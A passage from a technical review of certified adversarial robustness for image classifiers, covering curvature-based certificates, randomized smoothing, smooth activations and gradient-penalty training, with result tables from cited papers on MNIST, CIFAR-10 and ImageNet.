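over x′, for different values of the number η. The squared distance bends upwards at rate 1 in every direction. As long as η is no larger than 1/β in size, this outweighs any downward bend in ηF, the sum is convex, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The best value over all such η gives a certified radius. When the minimiser also happens to lie on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example for that rival class. On MNIST this happened for 44%, 23% and 20% of test images with two-, three- and four-layer networks trained with the curvature penalty, and for at most 2.2% with ordinary training.

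The penalty made a similar difference to the certified radii. Singla and Feizi compared their method with CROWN, an earlier one that encloses the network between linear functions, on sigmoid networks 1,024 units wide:

| Layers | Training | Clean accuracy | Mean radius, CROWN | Mean radius, curvature | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 0.284 | 0.485 | 54.2% |
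| 2 | Penalty | 98.1% | 0.325 | 0.847 | 83.5% |
| 3 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.0% |
| 3 | Penalty | 97.7% | 0.398 | 1.078 | 88.3% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 98.4% | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.0% |
| 4 | Penalty | 97.4% | 0.406 | 1.053 | 89.6% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above the stated size. On ordinary networks, the certified accuracy from the curvature bound falls sharply with depth and is lower than CROWN's from three layers on. Adding a small penalty in training makes the curvature bound do better than CROWN and lowers clean accuracy by about one point or less.

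Adding adversarial training made it possible to certify larger radii. At a radius of 1.58, the certified accuracies were 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for networks with two, three and four layers, while the competing methods, which propagate bounds through the network, reached at most 45%. Singla and Feizi computed certificates for 150 images, so the standard error is about four points. By default they tested only the rival class with the second-highest logit. A complete guarantee requires the smallest radius over all nine rivals, so these accuracies may be somewhat too high.

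A smoothness constant that holds only near the input can be smaller than one that holds everywhere. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi limited the activations' second derivatives to the values they can take within a ball around the input. This raised the mean radius from 0.50 to 0.58 with ordinary training, but only from 1.57 to 1.60 with the penalty and adversarial training. A radius computed this way is a guarantee only if it is no larger than the radius of the ball on which the constant holds. For deeper networks, the local constant brought no significant improvement.

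### Certified accuracy on colour images

Singla and Feizi left CIFAR-10 out of their main comparison because shallow fully connected networks classify it poorly. The compositional method, published in 2024, handles convolutional and residual layers and any ℓp norm. It requires only a Lipschitz gradient, so it covers activations such as ELU, which has no second derivative at zero.

Several refinements make the method's constants smaller. Bounding L with a product of layer norms allows for any activation slope between −1 and 1, but the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. Splitting the activation into a linear part with slope 1/2 and a remainder with slopes between −1/2 and 1/2 therefore gives a smaller L. The method can also fix one of the two points in the smoothness condition at x, because the proof of the two-sided bound always compares x with another point. Fixing one point at 2, for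 example, lowers the Lipschitz constant of tanh from 1 to less than 0.582.

The resulting CIFAR-10 accuracies, with ℓ2 radii in units of 1/255, were:

| Network and parameters | Training | Clean | Certified at 36 | At 72 | At 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Ordinary | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Lipschitz-based | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
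| Convolutional, 0.7 million | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected, 4 million | Ordinary | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, 4 million | Lipschitz-based | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, 4 million | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers, 1 million | Lipschitz-based | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz layers, 1 million | With curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

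Controlling curvature worked better than controlling the Lipschitz constant at every radius, generally by a wider margin at larger radii. On the 1-Lipschitz network, controlling curvature lowered clean accuracy by four points.

Calculating the constant takes little computation compared with searching for adversarial examples. The constant depends on the weights, not the image, so the simple version has to be computed only once for a trained network. After that, each certificate takes one gradient per rival class and a square root. The search by Singla and Feizi runs up to 600 gradient steps per rival class. During training, the norms of the weight matrices change little between updates, so one step of an iterative method is enough to keep each norm current.

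### Hessian bounds on small input sets

If the ball is too large for a useful bound, one can cut it into pieces and bound each piece separately. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, did this for networks that control machines. The aim there is to find which outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, for example to check whether a drone that starts anywhere in a region could hit an obstacle.

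For each piece their algorithm computes an upper bound from the Lipschitz constant and another from the gradient and the Hessian, and keeps the lower one. Under ℓ2, the gradient-based bound wins exactly when the radius of the piece is at most

2(Λ − ‖g‖)/β,

where Λ, ‖g‖ and β now refer to the output being bounded. For the loss of the logistic classifier this threshold is 1.41. The algorithm then splits the piece with the highest upper bound and repeats. The quadratic allowance shrinks faster than the Lipschitz one, so the gradient-based bound takes over as the pieces get smaller.

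Sharifi and Fazlyab compared their method with one that uses only the Lipschitz constant. On a simulated drone whose controller has six inputs and about 1,400 parameters, their method reduced the number of pieces from 4.9 million to 0.93 million and the run time from 679 to 386 seconds. In a harder test over ten time steps, their method proved that the drone avoids two obstacles, while the Lipschitz-only method exceeded its memory limit. The quality of the constant mattered as much as the use of the gradient. The drone problem took 711 seconds with simple products of layer norms and 181 seconds with constants from a slower but more accurate optimisation method.

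Splitting is impractical for images because it produces too many pieces. Halving each of six inputs gives 64 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image gives 2^3072.

### Smoothness from added noise

Smoothness can also come from averaging, with no conditions on the network. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at x with its average over noisy copies of the input,

ℓ̂(x) = average of ℓ(x + z),

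where each coordinate of z is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Moving x slides the bell curve that weights the average across a fixed loss surface. The bell curve is smooth, so the average is too, even if the surface underneath has kinks or jumps. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, show that if the original loss lies between 0 and B, the smoothed loss has a smoothness constant of 2B/σ² under ℓ2. This applies to ReLU networks, which otherwise have no finite β.

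A direct calculation gives a smaller constant. The second derivative of ℓ̂ in any direction is the average of ℓ(x + z)(s² − 1)/σ², where s is the component of the noise in that direction divided by σ. The factor s² − 1 averages to zero, and its positive part averages 0.484, so if the loss lies between 0 and B, the second derivative is at most 0.484B/σ² in size. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the usual choice is to smooth the network's decision instead. The loss is then 1 − p, where p is the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the correct class, and B = 1. For σ = 0.25, β is at most about 7.7.

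For smoothed classifiers, the quadratic bound improves on the standard certificate only when the gradient of p is small enough. The standard certificate uses p alone and guarantees a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.8, that radius is 0.21. For the same values, the quadratic bound certifies a radius of 0.28 if the gradient is zero, but only 0.17 if the gradient is as large as smoothing allows.

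*Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the largest radius that can be certified from p and the length of its gradient. In the same example, this radius is 0.21 for the largest possible gradient and 0.32 for a zero gradient. The gain shrinks as p rises. At p = 0.99, a zero gradient extends the radius only from 0.58 to 0.64.

A zero gradient helps so little because the wrong answers need not be spread evenly around the input. Two wrong regions on opposite sides of it, each containing half of the wrong answers, can cancel each other's effect on the gradient. Levine and colleagues can construct a classifier that attains their bound, so no proof from the same information can improve the bound.

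In practice the gain is smaller still, because both p and the gradient must be estimated from random samples. Levine and colleagues need samples for the gradient in proportion to the number of input coordinates. On digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, significant improvements appeared only at ten million samples per image. They also tried sampling the noise in opposite pairs, x + z and x − z, which measures how spread out the wrong answers are without estimating a gradient. This gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most clearly with a million samples per image. Any certificate from sampling also has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in some of their experiments.

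### The price of a proof

Critics object that proved constants are too loose for the networks people want to use, and are useful only for small or heavily constrained ones. The reported results support this objection. The average radius for an ordinary four-layer digit classifier was 0.005, and none of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had a certified image even at the smallest radius. The curvature penalty reduced the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 19 points. All the certified networks scored between 53% and 62% on clean images, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

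The ℓ2 radii also shrink when converted to an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains every perturbation that changes each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 108/√3072 ≈ 2 steps out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget is eight steps.

Supporters reply that the looseness comes from the way ordinary networks are trained, and that training on the bound removes much of it. The best evidence is a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 56.2%, for which the compositional method certified 47.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255. A PGD attack of the same size left 48.5% correct. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, so a better proof could add at most 1.3 points at this radius. The lower half of the two-sided bound gave a separate upper limit of 49.7% without an attack, by proving that 645 of the 10,000 test images have an adversarial example within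 the radius.

The reply is convincing about looseness, at least for small radii, but less so about accuracy. The fully connected network scored about 62% with or without the penalty, but the convolutional one had much more accuracy to lose. Training on the bound also doesn't help someone who has a large network and cannot retrain it. They can still use Gaussian smoothing, but its guarantee covers the averaged classifier, not the original, and each certificate in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments took at least 100,000 runs of the network.

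## Whether neural networks are smooth enough for the bound to hold

Standard image classifiers such as ResNets use ReLU units, whose kinks rule out a finite β. The gradients at two images on opposite sides of a kink can differ by a fixed amount, however close the images are. A valid β must be at least that amount divided by the distance between the images, and this ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks.

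### A kink that the clean input does not reveal

Suppose the attacker can move the input along only one direction, by a distance t of at most ε either way, and the loss is

ℓ(x + t) = max(0, K(t − a)), with 0 < a < ε.

At x the loss, the gradient and the Hessian are all zero, so the first-order estimate is zero at every budget, but the worst-case loss is K(ε − a). With K = 100, a = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, the worst-case loss is 2. For cross-entropy, this means the probability of the correct class has fallen from 100% to about 14%.

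Measuring the Hessian at more points doesn't help. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink and undefined at the kink itself, which a random sample of points will almost surely miss. Someone who sampled a million Hessians would measure a maximum curvature of zero and conclude that the input was safe. Random sampling also misses the kinks of a ReLU network, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature with a finite step.

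One way to make the smoothness condition usable again is to fix one of its two points at x, as in the anchored constant of *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. In the example, this constant is finite because the gradient doesn't change until the input has moved by a. It equals K/a = 10,000, which gives a bound of 4.5 on the remainder, when the true remainder is 2. But computing the constant requires knowing where the kink is, and it grows without limit as the kink approaches x.

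The other change is to allow for jumps explicitly:

‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖∗ ≤ β‖u − v‖ + C.

Integrating along the path as before gives a remainder of at most βε²/2 + Cε. The Cε term shrinks only as fast as the linear gain, as in the Hölder case κ = 0. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) adds constants of this kind to cover ReLU, although its gradients are with respect to the weights. The first-order estimate is still good if the gradient changes little compared with ‖g‖∗, as Bubeck and colleagues proved for wide random networks. Nobody has a comparable theorem for trained networks.

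### What it costs to smooth one ReLU

Another option is to replace ReLU with a smooth function. The softplus function with sharpness k is

s(z) = ln(1 + e^(kz))/k.

It lies above max(0, z) by ln(1 + e^(−k|z|))/k, which is largest at the kink, where it equals (ln 2)/k. Its slope σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative, kσ(1 − σ), is at most k/4. If a perturbation moves z by at most ε, the linear prediction for the softplus is therefore wrong by at most kε²/8. Using that prediction for the original ReLU adds the difference between the two functions, for a total error of at most

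(ln 2)/k + kε²/8.

A sharper softplus reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest at sharpness k = √(8 ln 2)/ε ≈ 2.35/ε, where it equals √((ln 2)/2)·ε, or about 0.59ε. For ε = 0.1, the best sharpness is 23.5 and the error bound is 0.059. For ε = 0.05, the best sharpness is 47 and the bound is 0.029. Halving ε therefore halves the error bound, whereas with a fixed β it would cut the bound to a quarter.

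A better smoothing cannot restore the quadratic rate. If the kink is at the clean input, the straight line closest to max(0, z) between −ε and ε is z/2 + ε/4, which is off by ε/4 at both ends and in the middle. Every linear prediction is therefore off by at least ε/4 somewhere in that interval, so its worst-case error cannot shrink faster than linearly in ε.

A finite β can also be too large to be useful. With k = 1,000, softplus differs from ReLU by less than 0.001, but its second derivative reaches 250. If z changes by 0.1, the formula allows an error of 1.25 in the linear prediction. The actual error can't exceed 0.1, because the slope stays between 0 and 1.

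### Smooth activations in adversarial training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether ReLU's kink weakens adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet using a single-step attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, then measured accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack. In some runs, they kept ReLU in the forward pass but used the slope of a softplus with k = 10 in the backward pass.

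| Where a smooth function replaces ReLU | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both sets of gradients | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| The whole network, softplus | about 69% | 38.7% |
| The whole network, SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

SiLU is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Switching to it raised robustness by more than nine points without reducing clean accuracy. However, 3.9 of the 5.7 points gained with softplus also appeared in networks that used smoother gradients during training but still had every kink when they classified the test images. Most of the softplus gain therefore comes from better training, and only the remaining 1.8 points can come from a smoother final network.

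Xie and colleagues ran a smaller test that bears more directly on the first-order estimate. They attacked an ordinarily trained ReLU network with a single step, and its accuracy was 16.9% when the attack used the exact gradient and 12.9% when it used the smoothed one. The smoothed gradient, which blurs nearby kinks, was therefore a better guide to the surrounding loss. For an adversarially trained network, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points.

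Smoothness brought less benefit when training used a stronger attack. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives accuracy on attacked images, with the smooth activations in order of decreasing curvature and ReLU as the baseline:

| Activation | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
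|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| GELU | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

Activation functions with less curvature narrowed the accuracy gap between training and test images, mainly by lowering accuracy on the training images. These networks also had a smaller largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, yet ReLU had the best checkpoint of all. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finished at 24.3% accuracy and ReLU at 18.8%, but stopping at the best checkpoint made them nearly equal, at 25.8% and 25.9%.

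Singla and colleagues found the same reduction in overfitting with LeakyReLU when its slopes on either side of the kink were close together (both are non-zero). The size of the jump in slope seems to matter more than whether there is one, as expected from the term Cε.

### Networks trained to have low curvature

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, penalise curvature throughout the network. They measure it by the ratio ‖H‖₂/‖g‖₂, which they call normalised curvature. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both its Hessian and its gradient by ten, so the ratio doesn't change. Multiplying the ratio by ε/2 gives the relative error in the two-sided bound, βε/(2‖g‖∗), with the local curvature ‖H‖₂ in place of β.

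The networks use softplus units with a trainable sharpness k, and training penalises large values of k. As k approaches zero, the value of a plain softplus at zero, (ln 2)/k, grows without limit and accumulates from layer to layer. Subtracting that value from the softplus prevents this, and the unit then approaches the linear function z/2. The design also sets the norm of each convolution to 1 and limits how much batch normalisation can amplify the signals between layers.

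The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and attacked with PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2. The baseline network used softplus with k = 1,000, which behaves almost like ReLU but has a measurable Hessian. The last column below is 2 divided by the mean normalised curvature, which is the distance at which the quadratic allowance would equal the linear gain if the curvature stayed at its average value.

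| Training | Clean | Attacked | Mean gradient norm | Mean normalised curvature | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 16.1% | 19.7 | 271 | 0.007 |
| Low curvature | 77.3% | 17.7% | 22.0 | 69.5 | 0.029 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 38.1% | 8.9 | 89.5 | 0.022 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 77.3% | 42.7% | 9.9 | 25.3 | 0.079 |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 45.0% | 8.0 | 63.8 | 0.031 |

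The low-curvature design cut the normalised curvature to about a quarter but improved robustness by only 1.6 points, because the loss was still steep. Once a penalty had reduced the gradient, the design added another 4.6 points. The five networks ranked in the same order under a stronger targeted attack. The design hardly affected clean accuracy. It made training about 1.6 times slower, or 3.5 times slower with the gradient penalty, while adversarial training made it about five times slower.

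At a budget of 0.2, none of these networks is smooth enough for the two-sided bound to be very informative. The allowance would be about 2.5 times the linear gain for the smoothest network and 27 times for the ordinary one. These figures come from averages over test images and from the most curved direction at each image, so the actual remainders may be much smaller. They could also be larger, because the curvature elsewhere in the ball may exceed its value at the image. Even if the ratio is at most τ throughout the ball, the gradient can still grow exponentially with distance, by a factor of up to e^(τr) at distance r.

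Measuring gradient and Hessian norms on training images would give too favourable a picture. Srinivas and colleagues report that both norms were more than ten times larger on test images. Normalised curvature was nearly the same on both sets, differing by 2.5% for the ordinary network and about 15% for the smoothest.

### Measured curvature and proved constants

The true constant lies between the sampled curvature, which can be too low, and the proved constant, which can be too high. Singla and Feizi computed both for their MNIST networks, all trained on perturbed digits. For the sampled curvature, they took the largest Hessian eigenvalue found at any relevant test image for each pair of classes, then averaged over the pairs. They computed the proved constants with the layer-by-layer rule.

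| Network | Curvature penalty | Largest measured curvature | Proved constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, sigmoid | None | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 2 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | None | 19 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 3 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | None | 87 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 4 layers, sigmoid | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 4 layers, tanh | None | 914 | 37 million | 41,000 |
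| 4 layers, tanh | 0.01 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 6.4 |

Without the penalty, the measured curvature of the sigmoid networks grows about twelvefold from two layers to four, while the proved constant grows almost 5,000-fold. Much of that growth probably comes from the method of proof, although the test images may have missed more strongly curved regions. The certified radius falls no faster than 1/√β, so a constant 3,949 times too large shrinks the radius by a factor of at most 63. The penalty reduces both the measured curvature and the proved constant and brings them within a factor of about six of each other, and the four-layer sigmoid network still classifies 97.8% of clean digits correctly.

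These constants don't exist for ReLU networks, but a quadratic can still bound a kinked function from one side. For example, (z + 1)²/4 is never below max(0, z). For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi found a quadratic that provably lies below the margin and certified a mean radius of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN.

### Smoothness in the inputs and in the weights

Papers on adversarial training often call the loss non-smooth when they mean that it is non-smooth in the weights. The constant β limits how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves, with the weights fixed. Training instead depends on the gradient with respect to the weights. We use P to denote the limit on how fast that gradient changes as the weights move, and Q for the limit as the input moves. A function can be smooth in one of these senses and not in another. For example, with a single input x and weight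 w, w²x is linear in the input but curved in the weight, while wx² is the reverse.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, start from an earlier result by Liu and colleagues. Let L(w) be the average worst-case loss over the training data for weights w. Then

‖∇L(w₁) − ∇L(w₂)‖ ≤ P‖w₁ − w₂‖ + 2εQ.

The last term doesn't vanish as the two sets of weights approach each other, because the worst perturbation may jump from one part of the ball to another. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞, each coordinate of the worst perturbation is ε or −ε, depending on the sign of the corresponding weight, and jumps by 2ε when that weight changes sign. Under ℓ2, the worst perturbation changes smoothly with the weights as long as they aren't all zero. The loss is equally smooth in the input under both norms.

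Kanai and colleagues also argue that flattening the loss in the input can make it less smooth in the weights. Suppose the loss near a peak inside the ball is −hδ²/2 + wδ, where h is the curvature and w is a weight. The peak is at δ = w/h. Changing w by 0.01 moves the peak by 0.001 when h = 10, but by 0.1 when h = 0.1 and the peak is flatter. This is a possible drawback of penalising input curvature, but it applies only to peaks inside the ball, and when the loss is nearly linear, the maximum usually lies on the boundary.

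### When the attacker changes a few pixels completely

Zhong and colleagues study sparse attacks, which can change only a limited number of pixels but can change each by any amount. They describe the loss under these attacks as much more craggy than under the usual budgets. Their theorems and most of their measurements concern smoothness in the weights. In one comparison, replacing a single-step attack with a multi-step one moved the weight gradient by an average distance of 15.8 for an attack on one pixel and below 0.001 for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. This measures how the weight gradient changes as the input moves, so it concerns Q rather than β, although Zhong and colleagues take it as evidence about the input space.

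Sparse attacks do strain the two-sided bound, for a different reason. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r allows a remainder of up to β₂r²/2, and the usual training budgets for CIFAR-10 permit very different lengths:

| Budget | Longest perturbation, ℓ2 | Largest allowed remainder |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125β₂ |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5β₂ |
| ℓ1, 24 | 4.9 | 12β₂ |
| 120 pixels | 19.0 | 180β₂ |

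The bound still holds for sparse attacks, because scaling down an allowed change affects the same pixels, so the straight path from x stays within the budget. But the first-order estimate becomes accurate only as perturbations shrink, and a sparse budget can't shrink below one pixel. Changing all three colour values of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of length 1.73, about the same as changing every value in the image by 8/255.

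The gradient describes the effect of a slight change to each pixel, so it may be a poor guide to which pixels do the most harm when replaced altogether. Zhong and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained against a single-step attack on 20 pixels. When they scaled that attack's perturbations between zero and full size, accuracy never fell below 69%. A stronger attack, also limited to 20 pixels, reduced accuracy to zero. It mostly changed different pixels, so rescaling the original perturbations could not reproduce its effect.

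## Whether a gradient penalty can replace training on perturbed inputs

Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes to searching for perturbations. If the first-order estimate were exact, the search would be unnecessary, because training could minimise the average of ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖∗ directly. The second term, called a gradient penalty, depends only on the gradient at the clean input. It leaves out the remainder, so how much robustness a network loses when the penalty replaces the search depends on that remainder.

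### Moving a whole dataset

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) connected the two kinds of training by letting the attacker alter a whole dataset at once. If the n training images are n equal piles of sand in the input space, moving the sand produces a new distribution of inputs. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is the smallest amount of movement that turns one into the other, measured using an exponent p. For finite p, the amount of movement is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance each grain travels. For p = ∞, it is the longest distance any grain travels. The worst-case expected loss is the highest average loss the attacker can produce by moving the training distribution a Wasserstein distance of at most α.

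With p = ∞, every grain may travel up to α, however far the others go. Each pile therefore moves to the worst point in its own ball, and the worst-case expected loss is the average of M(α) over the training images. This is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise. Averaging the two-sided bound over the images shows that it lies within βα²/2 of

average of ℓ(x) + α × average of ‖g‖∗.

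With finite p the images share one budget, so the attacker can save on images where the loss is flat and spend more where it is steep. Take two images with gradient norms of 1 and 7, and let α = 0.1. Under p = ∞ both move by 0.1, and the average linear gain is (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4. Under p = 2 the attacker does best by moving each image in proportion to its gradient norm, by 0.02 and 0.14, which gains (0.02 + 0.98)/2 = 0.5. That is α times the root mean square of the gradient norms, which is 5. For general p, the penalty is

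α × (average of ‖g‖∗^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Gao and colleagues show that the worst-case expected loss differs from the average loss plus this penalty by at most a constant times α^(κ+1), if the gradient satisfies the Hölder condition with exponent κ and p is at least κ + 1. For a smooth loss, κ is 1, so this bound on the difference shrinks with α², as before. In this case their constant is twice as large as necessary, because they use the largest change in the gradient along the path, whereas the earlier proof integrates the change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the upper bound for p = 2 with the sharper remainder βα²/2, and credits it to Shafiee and colleagues. It also proves the first-order expansion for starting distributions other than a finite dataset.

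For p = 1 and a linear classifier with logistic loss, Gao and colleagues prove that the worst-case expected loss is exactly the average loss plus α‖w‖∗. The logistic classifier with a clean loss of 0.127 and ‖w‖∗ = 5 would then have a worst case of 0.627 at α = 0.1, although no perturbation of size 0.1 raises its loss above 0.201. The attacker gets close to 0.627 by leaving almost all the probability mass in place and moving a tiny share very far, to where the loss increases at its maximum rate. This is very different from making small changes to every image, which corresponds to p = ∞.

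### What happens away from the limit

Gao and colleagues call the two problems asymptotically equivalent, meaning that as the budget α shrinks to zero, the difference between the worst-case expected loss and the penalised loss shrinks faster than α. At a fixed budget such as 8/255, only the remainder bound limits this difference, and that bound can be larger than the penalty itself.

The theorem also assumes fixed weights, but training changes the weights, and the constant in the remainder depends on them. The penalty doesn't prevent training from producing a network with a small gradient but high curvature, like network B in the earlier example.

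Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, replaces the bound on the second-order term with its exact value. For p = 2 and a one-dimensional input, with slope ℓ′ and second derivative ℓ″, that term is

(α²/2) × (average of ℓ″ℓ′²) / (average of ℓ′²).

The curvature at each input is weighted by the squared slope there, because the attacker moves steep inputs furthest. A bound with a single β applies the highest curvature to every input, so it can be far too high if the loss curves little at the steep inputs.

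However, the conditions are restrictive. The data distribution must have no point masses, which excludes a finite training set, and the slope must stay away from zero. The loss must also curve downwards at the data in a suitable sense (strong concavity is enough), which rules out convex losses such as the logistic loss. The formula therefore shows which curvature matters, but it doesn't bound the loss of an actual classifier.

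In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study how training behaves as the perturbation budget shrinks, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They use a close variant of adversarial training, which adds to the clean loss the largest change in the network's output, towards the wrong class, that any perturbation within the budget can cause. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow, and the budget and weight decay shrink together at suitable rates, a subsequence of the trained networks approaches a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises the average dual norm of the output's gradient with respect to the input, plus a measure of complexity.

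In this limit, training on perturbed inputs uses the size of the gradient to choose between equally accurate classifiers. This result is stronger than a statement about fixed weights, and it covers networks that have no finite β. But it doesn't provide a substitute that takes less computation, because at any positive budget the variant still needs a maximum over the whole ball, which is as hard to find as the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, the variant and ordinary adversarial training gave very similar results.

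### An old penalty with a new bound

The gradient penalty is much older than these theorems. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, by Finlay and Oberman, traces it to Drucker and LeCun, who used it in 1991 to make networks more accurate on new data. Their method, double backpropagation, computes the input gradient in one pass and differentiates its squared norm with respect to the weights in a second. Lyu and colleagues proposed gradient penalties as a defence against adversarial examples in 2015, and Ross and Doshi-Velez later did the same with the squared ℓ2 norm. The results were mixed, and worse than those of multi-step adversarial training. Researchers grew suspicious of small gradients because several defences that produced them turned out to be masking the gradient.

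Finlay and Oberman begin with a condition for safety that allows for this. They replace βε²/2 with a modulus of continuity,

ω(ε) = max [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩] over all inputs x and all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The term ω(ε) is the most the loss rises above its linear prediction. Unlike the local linearity measure γ, it covers all inputs at once and ignores cases where the loss falls below the prediction. If ℓ is the highest output of any wrong class minus the output of the correct class, the decision is safe when the correct class leads by more than ε‖g‖∗ + ω(ε).

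Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show how large the required lead is under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ordinary network had an average gradient norm of 3.05 and an estimated ω of 1.80. At those values an image would need a lead of 3.3, which is impossible because the outputs are probabilities and no lead can exceed 1. A network trained with a strong gradient penalty had values of 0.35 and 0.02, which lowered the required lead to 0.195. The penalty had therefore reduced both the gradient and the remainder, although the remainder was only estimated by sampling. An adversarially trained network had almost the same values, 0.40 and 0.02.

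### Where the squared norm comes from

A hard budget leads to a penalty on ‖g‖∗, but Finlay and Oberman penalise ‖g‖∗². The square appears if the attacker can make a change of any size but pays a price of ‖δ‖²/(2τ) for it. With a remainder of at most βr²/2, a perturbation of size r gains, after the price, no more than

r‖g‖∗ + βr²/2 − r²/(2τ).

If τβ is below 1, this expression has a peak at r = λ‖g‖∗, and its value there is

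(λ/2)‖g‖∗², with λ = τ/(1 − τβ).

For β = 10 and τ = 0.05, λ is 0.1. If τβ reaches 1, the curvature can offset the penalty on perturbation size however large the perturbation gets, and the bound becomes infinite. Finlay and Oberman state the same λ, but they write the remainder as Cε², where C is the largest Hessian norm. That remainder would give λ = τ/(1 − 2τC). Their stated λ is still correct because the remainder for a loss with that Hessian norm should be Cε²/2.

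In practice one picks λ by experiment, without knowing τ or β. Solving for τ shows what this choice conceals:

τ = λ/(1 + λβ).

A gradient penalty with λ fixed at 0.1 protects a network with β = 10 against an attacker with τ = 0.05. If β rises to 200 during training, the same λ corresponds to τ = 0.0048, an attacker whose objective penalizes the same perturbation about ten times as heavily. A gradient penalty of constant strength therefore protects against weaker attackers as the curvature grows.

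### Finite differences

Double backpropagation is slow on large networks, so Finlay and Oberman estimate the gradient norm from two values of the loss. They compute the gradient, scale it to a direction d of length 1, hold d fixed, and penalise

((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)².

The fraction equals ‖g‖₂ + R(hd)/h, where the second term is at most βh/2 in absolute value. For a defence against ℓ∞ attacks, d is sign(g) scaled to length 1, so the fraction estimates ‖g‖₁/√n, where n is the number of input coordinates. One ordinary backward pass finds the direction and another updates the weights. On CIFAR-10, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

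The error in the estimate is useful because it raises the penalty when the loss curves upward along d. Finlay and Oberman regard this as an indirect way to control ω. However, they set the step h to 0.01, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the penalty measures the change in loss over less than 1% of the distance an attacker can move the image.

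### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman used each method to train ReLU networks with the same architecture, then ran four attacks on 1,000 images. Two of the attacks do not rely on following the local gradient. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The last error column gives their upper bound, computed from the estimated ω.

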